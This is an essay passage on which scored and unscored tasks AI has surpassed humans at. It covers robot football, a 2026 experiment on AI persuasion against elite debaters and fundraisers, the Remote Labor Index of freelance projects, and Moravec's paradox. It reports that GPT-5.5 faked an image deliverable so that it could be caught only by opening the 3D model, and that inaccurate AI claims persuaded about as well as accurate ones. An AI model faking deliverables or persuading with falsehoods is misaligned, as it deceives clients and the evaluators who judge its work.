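### Scorable problems that resisted

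RoboCup teams have worked on robot football since the 1990s, but robots still can't compete with professional footballers, so a clear metric and decades of attention were evidently not enough to produce superhuman play.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists football among the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. He describes predicting stock prices and picking hit songs as hard for both. These also have exact metrics, since anyone can look up a share price or chart position, but they are weaker evidence than football. A trading firm whose program predicted prices well would have good reason to keep it secret, so success could go unconfirmed. A song's popularity may also depend on unpredictable luck.

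A robot football player needs motors, sensors and a battery as well as good software, and a robot that falls over takes time to get up and try again. The software may not hold robots back for much longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name scored 64.9% on a set of simulated robotics tasks, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor.

Machines took longer to do well on other scorable problems. Go programs remained weak for almost two decades after Deep Blue. In 2023 Declerck and colleagues listed MathQA, a set of mathematical questions in ordinary language, as a test on which people were still far ahead, with 87% correct against 54.2% for the best systems. Three years later, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Failure on a problem therefore reveals the limits of the methods of the time, but it is poor evidence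 of what machines will ever be able to do.

### Persuasion against champions

Persuasion had long seemed hard to score. The best-known test before 2026 was IBM's 2019 debate against Harish Natarajan, which compared the audience's opinions before and after. The result was exact, but it came from one audience and one motion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of comparison across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

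The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, and registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The software assigned persuaders at random, and nobody told participants whether theirs was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

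The AI persuaders were general-purpose models from several companies, with instructions to rely on information. They faced increasingly skilled people:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
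| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. Their average effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and the highest was four points below the AI's.

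The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers came from a company that had collected money for that charity for seven years. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

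These results are superhuman in the sense that the AI beat stated groups of experts at a defined task. Most of its advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

One could object that the AI's advantage here is writing speed rather than skill at persuasion. But Deep Blue also relied on speed, and chess players accept its victory. The objection is stronger for spoken debates and courtrooms, where nobody can deliver 294 words in a second.

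The metric also leaves out much of what people value in an argument. The persuaders who made the most factual claims changed opinions the most, but inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell the two apart.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations from either. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

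Persuasion looks like a case from world A. The models were built for general use, so the researchers only had to write a prompt and pay for a proper test. But the ability was probably noticed soon after it appeared. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI was, on average, no more persuasive than people, and IBM's machine lost its debate in 2019.

The test also took roughly 4,000 hours of conversation, at the typical lengths. Few other unscored fields have had a test on this scale.

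### Freelance work, judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work that a program can't score. Its 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay, include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The agent's *automation rate* is the share of projects on which it passes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy every item and still produce a design below professional standards.

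In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The following summer, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the rise to July and gives the figure as 16.1%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the score of the next-best model Anthropic listed.

Despite this rapid rise, 41.3% is not a superhuman result. Suppose that a second professional, exactly as good as the first, repeated every project. Judges would prefer each professional's version equally often, and ties count as passes. If *t* is the share of ties, the second professional would score

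$$\frac{1 + t}{2}$$

A model that equaled ordinary freelancers would score 50% if there were no ties and 70% if judges called 40% of the projects a tie. The model scored 41.3%, below both figures, so it has not yet matched ordinary freelancers across the whole set of projects, let alone the best ones.

Even a perfect score would show only that the AI had at least equalled one professional on each project. The index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with clients or colleagues. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also note that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

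The index helps tell the two worlds apart because people examined every attempt. In October 2025, almost all the attempts were plainly bad. Almost half the work was of poor quality, more than a third was incomplete, and some files would not open. Yet only three months earlier, AI models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had not been overlooking a large number of superhuman floor plans, which is what one would expect in world B.

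The failures also suggest why unscored work was harder. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check their own work or fix their mistakes, especially when that meant looking at a building design or playing a game. In later tests, the Center for AI Safety had a second AI agent criticise each piece of work until that agent approved it, and the results improved.

AI critics are much less reliable as final judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to agree with people's average verdict on earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the newest ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. A list of superhuman successes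 based on such judges might include many false ones.

The index also had to leave out work that was difficult to evaluate. It started with the 64 categories on the freelance website Upwork and excluded 21, some because the results take too long to appear, as with improving a website's search ranking.

### Where researchers looked, or what machines do well?

Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks people find hard are easy for AI and vice versa, reflects researchers' interests rather than facts about machines. The paradox comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could play checkers like an adult but could not see or move like a one-year-old.

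Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image, but nobody finds them interesting. Researchers also avoid tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as reading undeciphered ancient scripts. The remaining tasks are hard only for people or only for machines, so a chart of them will appear to confirm the paradox whatever the full set of tasks looks like.

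Moravec thought the pattern was real and came from evolution. Sight and movement evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and only "the thinnest veneer of human thought". In his view, reasoning seems difficult only because people aren't very good at it yet.

Moravec's paradox no longer holds as well for recognising objects in photographs, which was hard for machines until the breakthrough of 2012. Narayanan notes that most of the underlying ideas dated from the 1980s but needed graphics processors. What machines do well therefore depends on the available hardware and data, and a list of successes from 2005 would have been a misleading guide to their prospects in vision.

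Narayanan's argument works well for the choice of games, since habit and publicity explain why chess is on the list and Othello usually isn't. It works less well for robot football, which attracted plenty of researchers, or for the Remote Labor Index, where agents attempted a wide range of work and at first failed at nearly all of it. He also suggests that AI may struggle with legal reasoning because it can't write millions of arguments and get an immediate, accurate verdict on each. If so, the lack of a clear metric makes the task harder for AI, and the list reflects what machines can do as well as what researchers chose to work on.

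The evidence partly supports both views. Attention strongly influenced which scorable problems became famous successes. Difficulty was an obstacle for open-ended work at least until 2025, though that obstacle has been shrinking quickly. Unrecognised success seems to have been a factor in persuasion, but one field is too little evidence to tell how common it is.

### What the list says about unscored fields

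An entry on the list can prove that a success is possible. The persuasion result, for instance, shows that AI can surpass experts at a task without an automatic score. But the list doesn't record failed attempts, so it can't show how often AI would succeed at such tasks.

A field's absence from the list is harder to interpret. Legal argument might be missing because few people have tried to build a superhuman advocate, because the systems they built fell short, because nobody could arrange a convincing test, or because few people noticed a successful test. Each explanation implies a different forecast. If the only obstacle were the lack of a test, a well-funded study like the one on persuasion could add legal argument to the list within months.

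In the invented example, someone who knew that researchers had attempted eight unscored fields and certified one success could conclude only that the true number of successes in those fields was between one and eight. They could conclude nothing about the 72 fields that nobody had attempted. In reality, people don't even know the number of attempts.
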